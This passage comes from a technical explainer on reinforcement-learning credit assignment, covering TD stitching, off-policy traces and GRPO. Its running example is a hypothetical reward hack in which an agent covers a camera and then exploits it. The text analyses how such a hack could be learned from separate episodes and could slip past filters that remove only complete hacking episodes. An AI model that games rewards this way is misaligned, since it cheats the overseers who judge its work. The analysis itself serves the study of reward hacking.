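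Suppose each version has 1,000 visitors, 10% of them click, and 10% of those who click buy. The Monte Carlo estimate uses about 10 purchases per version and has a typical error of 31%. The TD estimate uses about 100 clicks per version and 10,000 visits to the checkout page, and has a typical error of 10%.

Cheikhi and Russo proved a general formula for this gain. They compared the two methods on a fixed batch of episodes, with a separate estimate for every state. As the batch grows, the ratio of their mean squared errors approaches

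$$\frac{\text{MSE}_{\text{TD}}(s)}{\text{MSE}_{\text{MC}}(s)} \to C(s)$$

For each state that can follow *s*, some fraction of all visits to it came through *s*. *C*(*s*) is a weighted average of these fractions, with more weight on states that often follow *s* and have uncertain outcomes. In the shop example, *C*(*s*) is 0.1. If the states that follow *s* can be reached only through *s*, then *C*(*s*) is 1 and the two methods have the same error.

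In the original running example, batch TD and batch Monte Carlo give identical estimates, because the agent can reach a covered camera only by preparing and an uncovered one only by skipping, so the two paths never meet before the end. Adding the 100 episodes that begin with the camera covered changes this, because only half of the visits to each covered state now come from preparing. If the agent behaved the same way in both groups, *C* would be 0.5, and TD would have half the mean squared error of Monte Carlo.

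Credit depends on the difference in value between two actions, and the gain can be much larger for that difference. Cheikhi and Russo simulated a random process with five states per layer and episodes of up to 120 steps. From 2,000 episodes, TD's mean squared error was about 5 times smaller than Monte Carlo's for the value of a state, and up to 100 times smaller for the difference between two states. Once two paths meet, TD uses the same estimate for everything that follows, so any error in that estimate cancels in the comparison. TD could therefore compare using a box to cover the camera with using a cloth, without noise from steps 2 to 9, but this cancellation doesn't help it compare preparing with skipping.

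Combining episodes can also reduce the data needed to value a rare sequence. In *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, Cheng and Weare (2024) studied chains of *n* states in which the event of interest becomes exponentially rarer as *n* grows. To reach a given relative accuracy, Monte Carlo can need exponentially many observed transitions, while batch TD needs at most about *n*³. In the version of the camera task where covering the camera takes three actions, each with a probability of 10%, and the agent then tries the exploit 20% of the time, a complete hack occurs once in 5,000 episodes. But if episodes started at every stage of the setup, each step in the sequence would be common.

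Cheng and Weare's result depends on starting episodes evenly across the chain. When episodes started mainly where the chain spends most of its time, TD's error grew exponentially too, and with 80 states the method usually gave no estimate.

Pooling also requires that what happens after the shared state not depend on how it was reached. If buyers at checkout behave differently depending on which page they came from, the TD estimate is biased. Likewise, if the exploit works behind the box that someone else left but not behind the agent's own cover, the value of 1.4 for preparing is wrong. A state that also recorded who covered the camera would remove this error, but the episodes would then no longer share a state, and TD's estimate for preparing would return to 0.9. Cheikhi and Russo describe this tension as an open problem, since a state that records the whole past leaves TD with no advantage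 over Monte Carlo.

### Exact and generalised stitching

In realistic tasks, an agent rarely returns to exactly the same state. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, compare an ant on a sheet of paper, whose path often crosses itself, with a fly in an empty room, whose path almost never does. They distinguish two kinds of stitching. In exact stitching, one training episode leads from the start to a waypoint and another leads from the same waypoint to the goal. In generalised stitching, the first episode ends at one waypoint and the second begins at a different one, so the learner has to recognise that the two are similar enough. Joining the episodes in the camera log takes exact stitching if the state records only that the camera is covered, but generalised stitching if the agent sees an image and the two covers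 look different.

An earlier paper, *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024), tested whether methods that treat reinforcement learning as imitation can stitch without TD. These methods learn which action came before each outcome in the data, and the user then requests an outcome, such as a location or a high return. In the camera log, preparing always came before a return of 0.9, so the method has no example to imitate when the user requests 1.9.

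Ghugare and colleagues proved that more data from the same sources need not fix this. If one group of agents travels only between certain places and a second group only between others, some pairs of start and goal will never occur in the same episode, however many episodes are collected. Most of the test pairs in a standard benchmark were already in its training data, so the researchers built new maze datasets to test pairs that were not. Two leading imitation methods performed poorly on them. For one of these methods, Decision Transformer, ten times more data made little difference and extra layers made none.

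Their remedy was to relabel the data. The algorithm takes an action and the outcome it led to, finds another episode that passed close to that outcome, and replaces the outcome with something that happened later in the second episode. In the camera log, this would label preparing as a step towards the exploit. The change improved results on five of six maze tasks. The method needs a way to measure how close states are, although simple pixel distance was often good enough for images.

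### Can full returns stitch after all?

Bortkiewicz and colleagues questioned whether TD is needed. Their agents lift boxes, move them to target positions on an open grid and put them down. Each agent trained on 500 million steps of its own experience. The generalisation gap is the difference between an agent's success rate on the training task and on a test task it never practised.

The Quarters test requires exact stitching. During training, the agent moves boxes from one quarter of a six-by-six grid to an adjacent quarter. At test time, it must move them to the diagonally opposite quarter, which it could do as two familiar moves. The Few-to-Many test requires generalised stitching, because some boxes start on their targets in every training episode, but none do at test time.

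| Test | TD critics | Monte Carlo critics |
|---|---|---|
| Quarters, one box | Near-perfect in training and test | Large gap |
| Quarters, more boxes | Gap widens, with 0% test success at four boxes | Almost no test success |
| Few-to-Many, three boxes with one already placed in training | Small gap, almost none for DQN | Small gap for two methods, poor results for a third |

Bortkiewicz and colleagues think the third Monte Carlo method in the last row, a full-return version of DQN, failed mainly because it explored badly. Contrastive reinforcement learning, another Monte Carlo method, still did well when it was trained to move three boxes and tested on moving four.

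Besides the type of stitching, the two tests differ in how easily the agent can end up in unfamiliar states. It can solve Few-to-Many without leaving the states it saw in training, but in Quarters it can create an arrangement it has never seen by carrying one box directly to the diagonal quarter while the others are still behind. Visual inspection showed that failures of this kind became more common as the number of boxes grew, so unfamiliar states partly explain TD's collapse at four boxes.

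The researchers then replaced the critics' two 256-unit layers with much larger networks of two blocks, each with four 1,024-unit layers. This narrowed the gap for both TD and Monte Carlo methods, and made more difference than the choice between them. But they ran this comparison only on Few-to-Many, where the Monte Carlo methods were already close, so it doesn't show that a larger network would close the wide gap in Quarters. The finding contrasts with Ghugare and colleagues' result for extra layers, though they enlarged an imitation policy trained on fixed data rather than a critic that learns from its own experience.

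A larger critic wouldn't make full returns work in the camera log. The critic has 100 examples there in which preparing led to a return of 0.9, and a larger network would fit that number more closely. The box-moving agents differ because they receive a goal as part of their input, and the test pairs a familiar state with a goal they never pursued from there. No training target contradicts a high value for that pair, so the network can generalise. Monte Carlo stitching is more plausible for a setup that the agent has seldom tried, where it resembles the way a critic can carry credit over to a camera in a second room.

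### Strategies that nobody performed

Logged data can therefore teach a hack even if no single episode contains all of it. Suppose the designers filter out every episode in which the agent covers the camera and then tries the exploit. The two-fragment log has no such episodes, so the filter removes nothing and Q-learning still values preparing at 1.9. Deleting the 100 episodes that contain only the exploit would work, because the remaining data would have no evidence that a covered camera can lead to more than 1. To prevent stitching, a filter has to check each part of every episode for unearned reward, even when the agent did nothing to set up the exploit.

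Replay creates the same opportunity during ordinary training. The stored experience might include old episodes in which the agent covered the camera and finished normally, and newer ones in which it found the camera already covered and tried the exploit. Q-learning can join the two even if the current agent almost never covers the camera.

Learners can outperform their data in this way on legitimate tasks. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) trained a scheduling system on random solutions, and it learned to produce better schedules than the individual ones in the log. The paper points out that the chance of logging one particular complete solution falls exponentially with its length, so useful pieces are much more likely to be spread over many episodes. It also notes that if a useful action is missing from the data, a cautious offline learner has no basis for assigning it a high value.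 Stitching can combine a setup and an exploit in a new way, but the exploit must appear somewhere in the data.

Even when a critic's values join a setup from one episode to an exploit from another, the policy may not act on them. *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a method that should in principle join episodes often failed to do so on robot manipulation tasks. The critic's values were accurate close to the training data and ranked better actions above the logged ones. But the robot chose among actions sampled from a model of the logged behaviour, which rarely produced the better ones. Sampling a wider range of actions improved performance.

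### Language-model agents

For a language model, the state is usually all the text so far. Two conversations share a state only if they are identical up to that point, so a critic that stored a separate value for each state could combine almost no experience from different conversations. To combine more, a neural network has to generalise across different histories that lead to the same situation.

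In *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) trained language models on fixed data with a form of Q-learning called ILQL. One test used data from the word-guessing game Wordle, with three groups of players. Strong players used one opening and won, a second group used the same opening and then played badly, and mediocre players opened differently. A critic trained on full returns rated the mediocre opening higher, because the strong one had a worse average result. ILQL rated the strong opening higher. The camera log poses the same problem, because preparing looks bad until the learner assumes a better follow-up. But the Wordle test wasn't a full test of stitching, because the data included complete games by the strong players.

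*LMRL Gym*, a set of eight text tasks by Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2023), lists stitching among the abilities it tests. The scores below are for small GPT-2 models, scaled so that 50 is the average return in the training data and 100 is the maximum.

| Task | ILQL | Full returns |
|---|---|---|
| Maze, position given | 99.9 | 75.0 |
| Maze, position hidden | 76.3 | 52.4 |
| Wordle | 97.7 | 94.9 |
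| Twenty Questions | 82.9 | 87.1 |
| Guess My City | 75.0 | 88.0 |
| Car sales | 46.3 | 57.2 |

ILQL did better than full returns in the mazes but worse in dialogue. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that TD learning may be harder to scale to complex text. Shared states could also explain the difference, since the first maze describes a position in the same words however the agent reached it, while conversations rarely repeat. The scores aren't enough to tell, because the tasks also test other abilities and don't hold out particular combinations of steps. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) avoids Q-learning for dialogue, partly because the critic has to estimate the value of replies that aren't in the data and can overestimate it.

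Several methods from 2026 combine information across a language-model agent's attempts without training a critic. They collect several attempts at the same task, merge matching states into one graph, and pass the final rewards back through it. *RewardFlow* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2026) bases each state's value on its shortest observed path to success. An action in a failed attempt can then earn credit if another attempt succeeded from the state it led to. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, RewardFlow's success rate was 29.7 percentage points higher than that of GiGPO, which also compares actions at shared states but scores each one by what followed in its own attempt. The gain was 6.2 points on household and shopping tasks combined.

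*Back to the Definition* (Yao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) averages over the actions that the attempts took, so its values behave like those of TD, while *RewardFlow*'s are closer to those of Q-learning. If only one of many attempts found an exploit after the camera was covered, *RewardFlow* would give the covered camera the same value as if they all had, but *Back to the Definition* would raise its value only slightly. *Back to the Definition* can merge situations that match exactly or that have similar numerical representations, so it could in principle perform either kind of stitching. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026) and *GraphHCA* (2026) also merge attempts into a shared graph.

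None of these studies involved a reward hack, and there appears to be no published case of a learner assembling one from separate episodes. One of Ghugare and colleagues' tasks has a similar structure. An agent can collect two keys for one point each, but every training episode comes from a policy that collects only one of them. In the test, the agent is given a target return of 2, which requires both keys. An imitation method did better on this test when trained on relabelled data. If the agent had been meant to take only one key, just as only one box was meant to go in the hole in the camera puzzle, the same result would have been a reward hack assembled from separate episodes.

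## What happens to the credit when the data come from a different policy?

A learner that reuses old episodes, or explores by taking some actions at random, learns from behaviour that differs from the policy it is trying to improve. One-step Q-learning can use such data because its target uses the next action with the highest estimated value, even if the agent took a different one. Full returns and traces cover more steps, so they also depend on the actions the agent took next.

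The behaviour policy is the one that produced the data, and the target policy is the one the learner wants to evaluate. Full returns undervalue preparing if the agent in the data seldom used the exploit and the target policy always does, but they can also overvalue it. If the data come from an agent that exploits 80% of the time and the target policy does so only 5% of the time, full returns value preparing at 1.7, when its true value under the target policy is 0.95, less than that of skipping. More data from the same agent makes the estimate more precise but does not correct this error. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, describe ordinary multi-step traces as contaminated by the behaviour policy.

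### Importance ratios

The standard correction gives more weight to episodes that the target policy would have produced more often. For each action, it uses the ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where π is the target policy and μ the behaviour policy. To estimate the value of preparing, the learner multiplies each return by the ratios of all the actions after step 1. Preparing itself needs no ratio, because its value is the return given that the agent prepares.

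If the agent exploited 20% of the time and the target policy would do so 80% of the time, the exploit has a ratio of 4 and finishing normally has a ratio of 0.25. The corrected average is −0.1 + (0.2 × 4 × 2) + (0.8 × 0.25 × 1) = 1.7, which is the correct value for the target policy.

But the product also includes actions that make no difference. Suppose that at each of steps 2 to 9 the agent presses one of two buttons that do nothing. The target policy always presses the left one, and the agent pressed it 90% of the time. Each left press has a ratio of 1.11 and each right press has a ratio of 0. Over eight steps, the product is 2.3 in 43% of episodes and 0 in the rest. Over 50 steps, it is 194 in 0.5% of episodes and 0 in the rest. The average weight is 1 in both cases, but the variance rises from 1.3 to 193. If the ratios at *n* steps are independent and equally spread,

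$$\text{Var}(\rho_1 \rho_2 \cdots \rho_n) = \big(\mathbb{E}[\rho^2]\big)^n - 1$$

so the variance grows exponentially with the gap between setup and exploit.

Precup and colleagues reduced the variance of importance sampling by weighting each reward only by the ratios for the actions up to that reward. This helps with random rewards at the early steps, but the exploit's reward comes last, so it is still multiplied by every ratio. They also tested dividing by the sum of the weights, which adds some bias but makes the estimates vary less.

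### Rules for cutting the trace

Most later methods shrink the ratios, or avoid them, and let bootstrapping fill the gap. Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2016), in *Safe and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, put several of these methods in a common form. With the running example's step numbers, the update to the value of the first action is

$$\Delta Q(s_1, a_1) = \alpha \sum_{t \ge 1} \gamma^{t-1} \Big(\prod_{k=2}^{t} c_k\Big)\,\delta_t$$

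where δ is the TD error for the target policy. The coefficient $c_k$ sets how much of a later TD error passes back through the action at step *k*. For the TD error at step 1 the product is empty and counts as 1.

| Rule | Coefficient for a later action | What the values converge to |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | λπ/μ | The target policy's values, but with high variance |
| Watkins's Q(λ) | λ if the action is greedy, otherwise 0 | The optimal values |
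| Peng's Q(λ) | λ | Biased values if the behaviour policy stays fixed |
| Tree Backup | λπ | The target policy's values |
| Retrace | λ × min(1, π/μ) | The target policy's values |
| V-trace | λ × min(c̄, π/μ) | The values of a policy between μ and π |

**Watkins's Q(λ)** evaluates the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimated value. The trace ends at the first action that isn't greedy. If each of the eight middle actions is greedy with probability 0.9, the trace lasts through all of them 43% of the time, and through 50 such actions 0.5% of the time. Christopher Watkins proposed the rule in 1989, and Munos and colleagues were the first to prove that it converges, under some technical conditions.

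**Peng's Q(λ)** never cuts the trace. In *Revisiting Peng's Q(λ) for Modern Reinforcement Learning*, Kozuno, Tang and colleagues (2021) proved that with a fixed behaviour policy, it learns the values of a mixture of two policies. The behaviour policy has weight λ, and the policy that makes the mixture as good as possible has weight 1 − λ. If the data contain the exploit 5% of the time and λ is 0.9, the mixture includes the exploit 14.5% of the time, and preparing is worth 1.045, just above skipping. At λ = 1, preparing is worth 0.95, the same as under the uncorrected return. The rule reaches the optimal policy if the behaviour policy slowly follows the greedy one, and in simulated control tasks it often did better than rules that cut the trace.

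**Tree Backup**, introduced by Precup and colleagues, multiplies the trace by the target policy's probability of taking each action. It can be used without knowing the behaviour policy, but it shrinks the trace even when the two policies are identical. If both choose buttons at random, eight presses leave 0.5⁸, or 0.4%, of the trace. Tree Backup was still the most efficient method in the medium and long run in tests on 100 randomly generated tasks, though the researchers rescaled its traces to stop them decaying too fast.

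**Retrace**, from Munos and colleagues, uses the importance ratio but caps it at 1. The product of the capped ratios can't exceed 1, and at λ = 1 it stays at 1 if the data come from the target policy, so no credit is lost. On 60 Atari games with replayed experience, Retrace had the best score in 30 and Tree Backup in 15. Both were far ahead of Q-learning early in training.

Munos and colleagues call a rule safe if it converges whatever policy produced the data. Watkins's rule, Tree Backup and Retrace are safe, but Peng's rule isn't. This kind of safety doesn't prevent reward hacking, since a safe rule will eventually learn that preparing and then exploiting is worth 1.9. The convergence proofs assume a separate estimate for every state and action. The theory is less complete for critics that use features, although *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with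 Markovian Noise* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2024) extends a standard stability theorem in a way that helps analyse off-policy traces with linear critics.

### When the exploit is still exploratory

In the formula above, the product starts with the action after the one whose value is changing. A cut at an exploratory action therefore removes credit from the actions before it, but not from that action itself. A rare setup doesn't hinder this kind of trace, but a rare exploit hinders credit from reaching the setup because it comes between the setup and the reward.

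Suppose a learner uses Watkins's rule with λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1. It already values finishing normally at 1, but it has never tried the exploit with the camera covered and values that at 0. The first time it completes the hack, the TD error at step 10 is 2, and the exploit's value rises to 0.2. The setup gets no credit from this error because the exploit isn't the greedy action, so its coefficient is 0.

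The exploit's estimated value exceeds 1 only on the seventh success. At the starting rates, the complete hack occurs in 2% of episodes, so this takes about 350 episodes. The estimated value of the best action at step 10 then rises from 1 to 1.04, and the increase enters the TD error at step 9 through bootstrapping. The trace can carry it back to step 1 whenever the agent takes only greedy actions between those steps, even if the agent then finishes normally. Full returns would have credited the setup after the first hack.

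The length of the wait depends on the starting estimates. If both endings start at 1.0, a single success makes the exploit the greedy choice. The wait is longer if the exploit works only some of the time, and it never ends if the exploit earns less reward on average than finishing normally.

*Temporal Second Difference Traces* (Bloch, 2011) works through a small case of the same problem. An agent moves from state A to state C for a reward of −1, then chooses an ending worth 1 or 10. In the first episode it takes the ending worth 1. In the second it tries the other ending, whose estimate is still 0. Because that choice isn't greedy, Watkins's rule clears the trace. The estimate for the better ending rises to 10, but the estimate for the move from A to C stays at 0 when it should be 9. One of Bloch's remedies, Optimistic Q(λ), keeps the trace after an exploratory action but allows only updates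 that raise a value. That would credit the setup after the first hack. But with the random rewards in the running example, it would also learn from lucky runs that follow an exploratory button press and ignore many of the unlucky ones.

Cutting the trace is correct for the policy the learner is evaluating, because a greedy policy that always finishes normally would lose 0.1 by preparing. But it is a problem for learning the hack, because that policy is about to change.

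Switching to Tree Backup or Retrace doesn't help while the target policy is greedy. Shi, Li and colleagues (2019) point out in *TBQ(σ)* that both methods then reduce to Watkins's rule. A less greedy target policy lets some credit through. If the exploit has a 5% probability under the target policy and 20% under the policy that generated the data, Retrace passes back a quarter of the exploit's TD error and Tree Backup passes back a twentieth. But the value of preparing under that target policy would still be only 0.95.

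The order of learning is different if the exploit is already greedy, perhaps because the agent has often found the camera covered by someone else's box. The agent might then cover the camera while exploring at random, and if the trace survives the middle steps, this exploratory action gets full credit at once. If covering the camera takes three exploratory actions, only the third gets this credit. The second gets it only after the third has become greedy, and the first only after the second has. The agent therefore learns a long setup backwards, one action at a time.

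### Why λ = 1 no longer means full returns

With on-policy traces, setting λ to 1 preserves the setup's credit when the state doesn't show whether the camera is covered. This doesn't work with off-policy traces. Sutton, Mahmood and colleagues (2014) note in *A new Q(λ) with interim forward view and Monte Carlo equivalence* that Watkins's rule and its successors bootstrap at every exploratory action, whatever λ is.

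Suppose the camera is hidden from step 2 onwards and the exploit is already the greedy action at step 10. The agent takes the greedy action 90% of the time at every step after the first. If it deviates anywhere, the update uses an estimate that is the same with and without preparation. With *n* middle steps, the expected credit for preparing minus the credit for skipping is

$$-0.1 + 0.9^{\,n+1}$$

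at λ = 1. This is 0.29 for the eight middle steps of the running example, when the true difference for the greedy policy is 0.9. It becomes negative once there are more than 20 middle steps, and then Watkins's rule teaches the agent not to prepare, however many episodes it sees.

Sutton and colleagues designed a version of Q(λ) that can undo its earlier updates when the agent departs from the target policy, so that λ = 1 again gives Monte Carlo learning and the algorithm no longer has to bootstrap from the misleading states. But if the exploit is an exploratory action, its ratio is still 0, so the setup still gets no credit for the reward.

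### V-trace and the setup's own ratio

*IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) introduced V-trace for systems in which many copies of an agent collect experience while a central learner updates the policy, so the copies are always slightly out of date. V-trace uses a critic that values states rather than actions, and it caps the importance ratios in two places. The cap c̄ limits how far back TD errors travel, which affects the speed and noise of learning. The cap ρ̄ limits the weight of each TD error where it occurs, which changes the values the critic converges to.

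Suppose ρ̄ is 1 and the learner would exploit 80% of the time, but the copies do so only 20% of the time. V-trace then evaluates a policy that exploits 50% of the time, according to Espeholt and colleagues' formula. It values the covered camera at 1.5 instead of 1.8, so an exploit that is quickly becoming more common gets too little credit until the copies catch up.

The update to the policy itself is

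$$\rho_s\,\nabla \log \pi(a_s \mid x_s)\,\big(r_s + \gamma v_{s+1} - V(x_s)\big)$$

where $x_s$ is the state at step *s* and $v_{s+1}$ is the V-trace target for the next state. The ratio at the front belongs to the action that receives the credit. If the copies prepare 10% of the time and the learner would do so 1% of the time, each episode with preparation has a tenth of the normal weight at step 1. Without the cap, the average update is the same as if the learner had collected its own data. Extra exploration of the setup therefore makes the credit less noisy but no larger. In a Q-based method, every episode with preparation changes the value of preparing at full strength, however seldom the target policy would choose it.

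V-trace helps an early-stage hack in one respect, because its target policy normally gives every action some probability. An exploit that the learner rarely chooses therefore has a small but nonzero ratio, and a little of its reward reaches the setup straight away.

### Traces that take account of the whole path

Retrace caps each ratio separately, so it lowers the trace for every action that the target policy disfavours and never raises it again. *Trajectory-Aware Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Daley, White and colleagues, 2023) shows this drawback in its Tightrope Problem. An agent must choose the correct one of two actions in each of *n* states to earn one point at the end, and any wrong action ends the episode. The data come from random choices. The target policy takes its greedy action with probability 1 − ε, but in *k* of the states the greedy action is the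 wrong one.

After a successful episode, the weights for crediting the first action are

$$\text{importance sampling: } \lambda^n\,[2(1-\varepsilon)]^{n-k}(2\varepsilon)^k \qquad\quad \text{Retrace: } \lambda^n\,(2\varepsilon)^k$$

With ten states, three wrong preferences, ε = 0.1 and λ = 1, importance sampling gives a weight of 0.49 and Retrace gives 0.008. Retrace caps each ratio at 1, which lowers the seven ratios of 1.8 to 1 but leaves the three ratios of 0.2 unchanged.

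Daley and colleagues' alternative, Recency-Bounded Importance Sampling (RBIS), lets the trace recover. If $\beta_t$ is the trace *t* steps after the action that receives credit, the rule is

$$\beta_t = \min\big(\lambda^t,\; \beta_{t-1}\,\rho_t\big)$$

The RBIS trace is never smaller than Retrace's and never exceeds λᵗ. How much it helps a setup depends on when the unlikely action occurs. For example, let λ be 0.9 and let nine actions follow the setup, eight with a ratio of 2 and one with a ratio of 0.25. Retrace's trace ends at 0.10 wherever the unlikely action falls. The RBIS trace recovers fully to 0.39 if that action comes first, but ends at 0.11 if it comes last. In the running example the exploit comes last, so if it was exploratory, RBIS gives the setup little more credit than Retrace does, and no more if the exploit's ratio is 0. RBIS would help more if the setup were followed by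 a few unlikely moves and then a long stretch of ordinary ones.

The paper proves that any such rule converges to the correct values if $\beta_t \le \beta_{t-1}\rho_t$ at every step. The result covers expected updates with a separate estimate for each state and action. RBIS meets the condition. A rule that multiplies all the ratios and caps the product at 1 seems cautious but can break it. When the condition fails, some bootstrapped values have negative weights in the target. Daley and colleagues found a problem with one state and two actions where repeated updates under the capped rule can diverge.

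They tested four methods in a five-by-five grid where a choice at a fork decides whether the agent takes the short or the long path to the goal. The agent acted at random for five episodes and then explored on 20% of steps. Averaged over 1,000 runs, with each method at its best λ, RBIS learned significantly faster than Retrace and the two other methods, both trajectory-aware. No method did best at λ = 1, and the capped product did very badly near that value. In three further grids, RBIS again did best at lower values of λ and was about level with Retrace as λ approached 1. These tasks are small and have no random rewards, so the results give little evidence about noisy tasks.

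### Stale data in language-model training

Reinforcement learning for a language model alternates between generating responses and updating the model. Asynchronous systems instead do both at once to avoid idle machines, so the model that generated a response may be several updates behind the one being trained. Each action is a token (a word or part of a word), and a response can contain thousands of them.

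*Stable Asynchrony* (2026) starts from the exact correction, which weights a whole response by its sequence-level ratio. The later *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) starts from the same correction and writes the ratio as the product of all the token ratios. Even tiny differences between the two models compound in this product. If the token ratios are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.05, the product has a variance of about 11 over 1,000 tokens and about 70 billion over 10,000. Every token also gets the same weight, so the credit for an early setup depends on the ratios of thousands of unrelated tokens.

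Many systems therefore weight each token only by its own ratio. This is much steadier, but it ignores how the current model would continue the response, so the setup's credit lags behind changes in the exploit rate. Suppose that preparing and exploiting are two tokens in one response, and that the older model exploited 20% of the time while the current one does so 80% of the time. With per-token ratios and full returns, the advantage of preparing over skipping estimated from stale responses is 0.1, when it is now 0.7. If training has instead reduced the exploit rate from 80% to 5%, the estimate is 0.7, when the advantage is now −0.05.

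Clipping adds a further distortion. As *COPC* (2026) sets out, PPO-style training maximises the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

Suppose ε is 0.2, the older model prepared 1% of the time and the current one does so 1.3% of the time. The ratio is 1.3, so a response with a positive advantage no longer makes preparing more likely, but one with a negative advantage still makes it less likely. When returns are noisy, the clip removes lucky episodes from the update and keeps unlucky ones, which pushes the probability of preparing back down. Even with fresh data, that probability can grow by only about 20% per batch, so it needs at least 22 batches to go from 1% to 50%.

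With stale data, a token's ratio can reach the clipping limit before the current update begins. *AsyncWebRL* (2026), which trains agents to use websites, reports that staleness alone triggers clipping at many tokens and slows training substantially. To avoid this, it uses one ratio to correct for staleness and clips only a second ratio, which measures how far the current update has moved the model.

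*LlamaRL* (2025) instead caps the ratio and keeps the gradient. In the example, a cap of 1.2 would give the setup slightly too little weight but would treat good and bad outcomes alike. Raising the cap reduces bias but increases variance. This one-sided cap did better than PPO's clipping in early tests. The report on the language model *GLM-5* (2026) describes a stricter rule that masks tokens whose ratio falls above or below an allowed range.

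In long tasks, early tokens are the most exposed to these limits. *Training Large Language Models for Small-Molecule Design with Synthetic Task Scaling* (2026) describes a system that updates the model while an episode is still running, so a newer version may produce the later actions. The setup then comes from the oldest version in the episode, and the setup's ratio has had the most time to drift. *GLM-5* also drops some of the most off-policy episodes, and notes that very long episodes are especially likely to become off-policy. Such a filter would tend to remove hacks whose setup and exploit are far apart, but it would also remove long legitimate plans.

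Using one limit for all tokens may also be a mistake. *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that ratios naturally vary more where the model is uncertain about the next token, and argues that fixed limits discard useful exploration there. Its method, which scales the limit to that uncertainty, trained stably on data up to 30 versions old and matched synchronous training at 2.6 times the speed. By the same logic, a setup action would keep more of its credit if the model is undecided about taking it than if the model almost always skips it.

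All of these corrections require the probabilities that the older model gave to its tokens. *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (2026) points out that the model version needed for a clean correction may no longer be available, which makes it unclear what the ratio measures even before any clipping. None of these papers tests a reward hack, so the effects on setup actions described here follow from the update rules and have not been measured.

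## Without a critic, how does one final score reach a language model's early tokens?

Many language models now train without a critic. The best-known method of this kind is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt, the model writes a group of *G* responses, and each response gets one score, *R*. GRPO turns the score into an advantage by comparing it with the rest of the group:

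$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Every token in the response then gets this same advantage.

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives GRPO's rule as REINFORCE with the group's mean score as the baseline. GRPO is therefore a Monte Carlo method. It uses the whole response's score and needs no estimate of how well the response was going at any earlier point. A setup phrase at token 10 gets as much credit as the exploit at token 5,000, but so do a false start and a closing remark.

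In agent training, credit also reaches earlier turns, because GRPO applies one advantage to all the tokens the agent wrote (*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). *DRACO* (2026) calls this the method's defining limitation, since every decision in a long task receives identical credit. The importance ratios and clipping from the previous section make some tokens' updates larger than others, but *Self-Credit* (2026) points out that these differences don't reflect how much each action contributed to the outcome.

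### A group of ten

Suppose the model writes ten responses to one prompt, and a test program scores each response 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. Two responses contain a setup step near the beginning, and one of them passes. The other eight have no setup step, and two of them pass. The mean score is 0.3. Before dividing by the standard deviation, each pass has an advantage of +0.7 and each failure has an advantage of −0.3.

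| | Passes (+0.7 each) | Failures (−0.3 each) | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the setup | 1 | 1 | +0.4 |
| Without the setup | 2 | 6 | −0.4 |

The setup gets positive credit because half of the responses with it pass, compared with a quarter of those without it. GRPO never has to work out which step caused the pass. To see what it computes instead, let $m_i$ be 1 if response *i* contains the setup and 0 if it doesn't. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so subtracting the average of *m* changes nothing:

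$$\sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})\,m_i = \sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})(m_i - \bar{m}) = G \times \text{Cov}(R, m)$$

The total credit for any feature of a response is thus its covariance with the score, multiplied by the group size. Here the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.04, which is the share of responses with the setup, times the share without it, times the difference in their pass rates. The average push on preparing under REINFORCE had the same form.

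A single group is weak evidence of whether the setup helps. If the setup made no difference and the three passes fell at random among the ten responses, at least one pass would still land on a setup response 53% of the time, giving the setup +0.4 or more. The rest of the time it would get −0.6, and its average over many groups would be zero. By the two-standard-error test, it takes about 95 responses, or roughly ten such groups, to distinguish a 50% pass rate from a 25% one.

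Responses in a group often begin with the same words. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) shows that GRPO in effect scores such a shared opening by the mean score of the responses that begin with it. If the two setup responses share their opening, that mean is 0.5, which is 0.2 above the group's mean. It is a rough Monte Carlo estimate, from two responses, of the value of the state after the setup.

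### The same number, but different average credit

Although every token in a response gets the same number, tokens don't all get the same credit on average. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, prove this for responses with a pass-or-fail score. Let *p*(*s*) be the probability of passing from state *s*, and let $\Delta p_t$ be the change in that probability when the model writes token *t*. The changes add up to the difference between the final score and the initial chance of passing:

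$$R - p(s_0) = \sum_t \Delta p_t$$

GRPO multiplies each token's gradient by this whole sum. But the changes before a token are already fixed when the model samples it, so they contribute zero on average, for the same reason that a baseline does. The changes after it also average zero, because *p* already accounts for what the model is likely to do next, which leaves only the token's own change. In the group of ten, if the observed rates are the true ones, writing the setup raises the chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.5, so it gets an average credit of 0.2. A filler word that leaves the chance at 0.3 gets zero credit on average, though in any one response it gets the same number as the setup.

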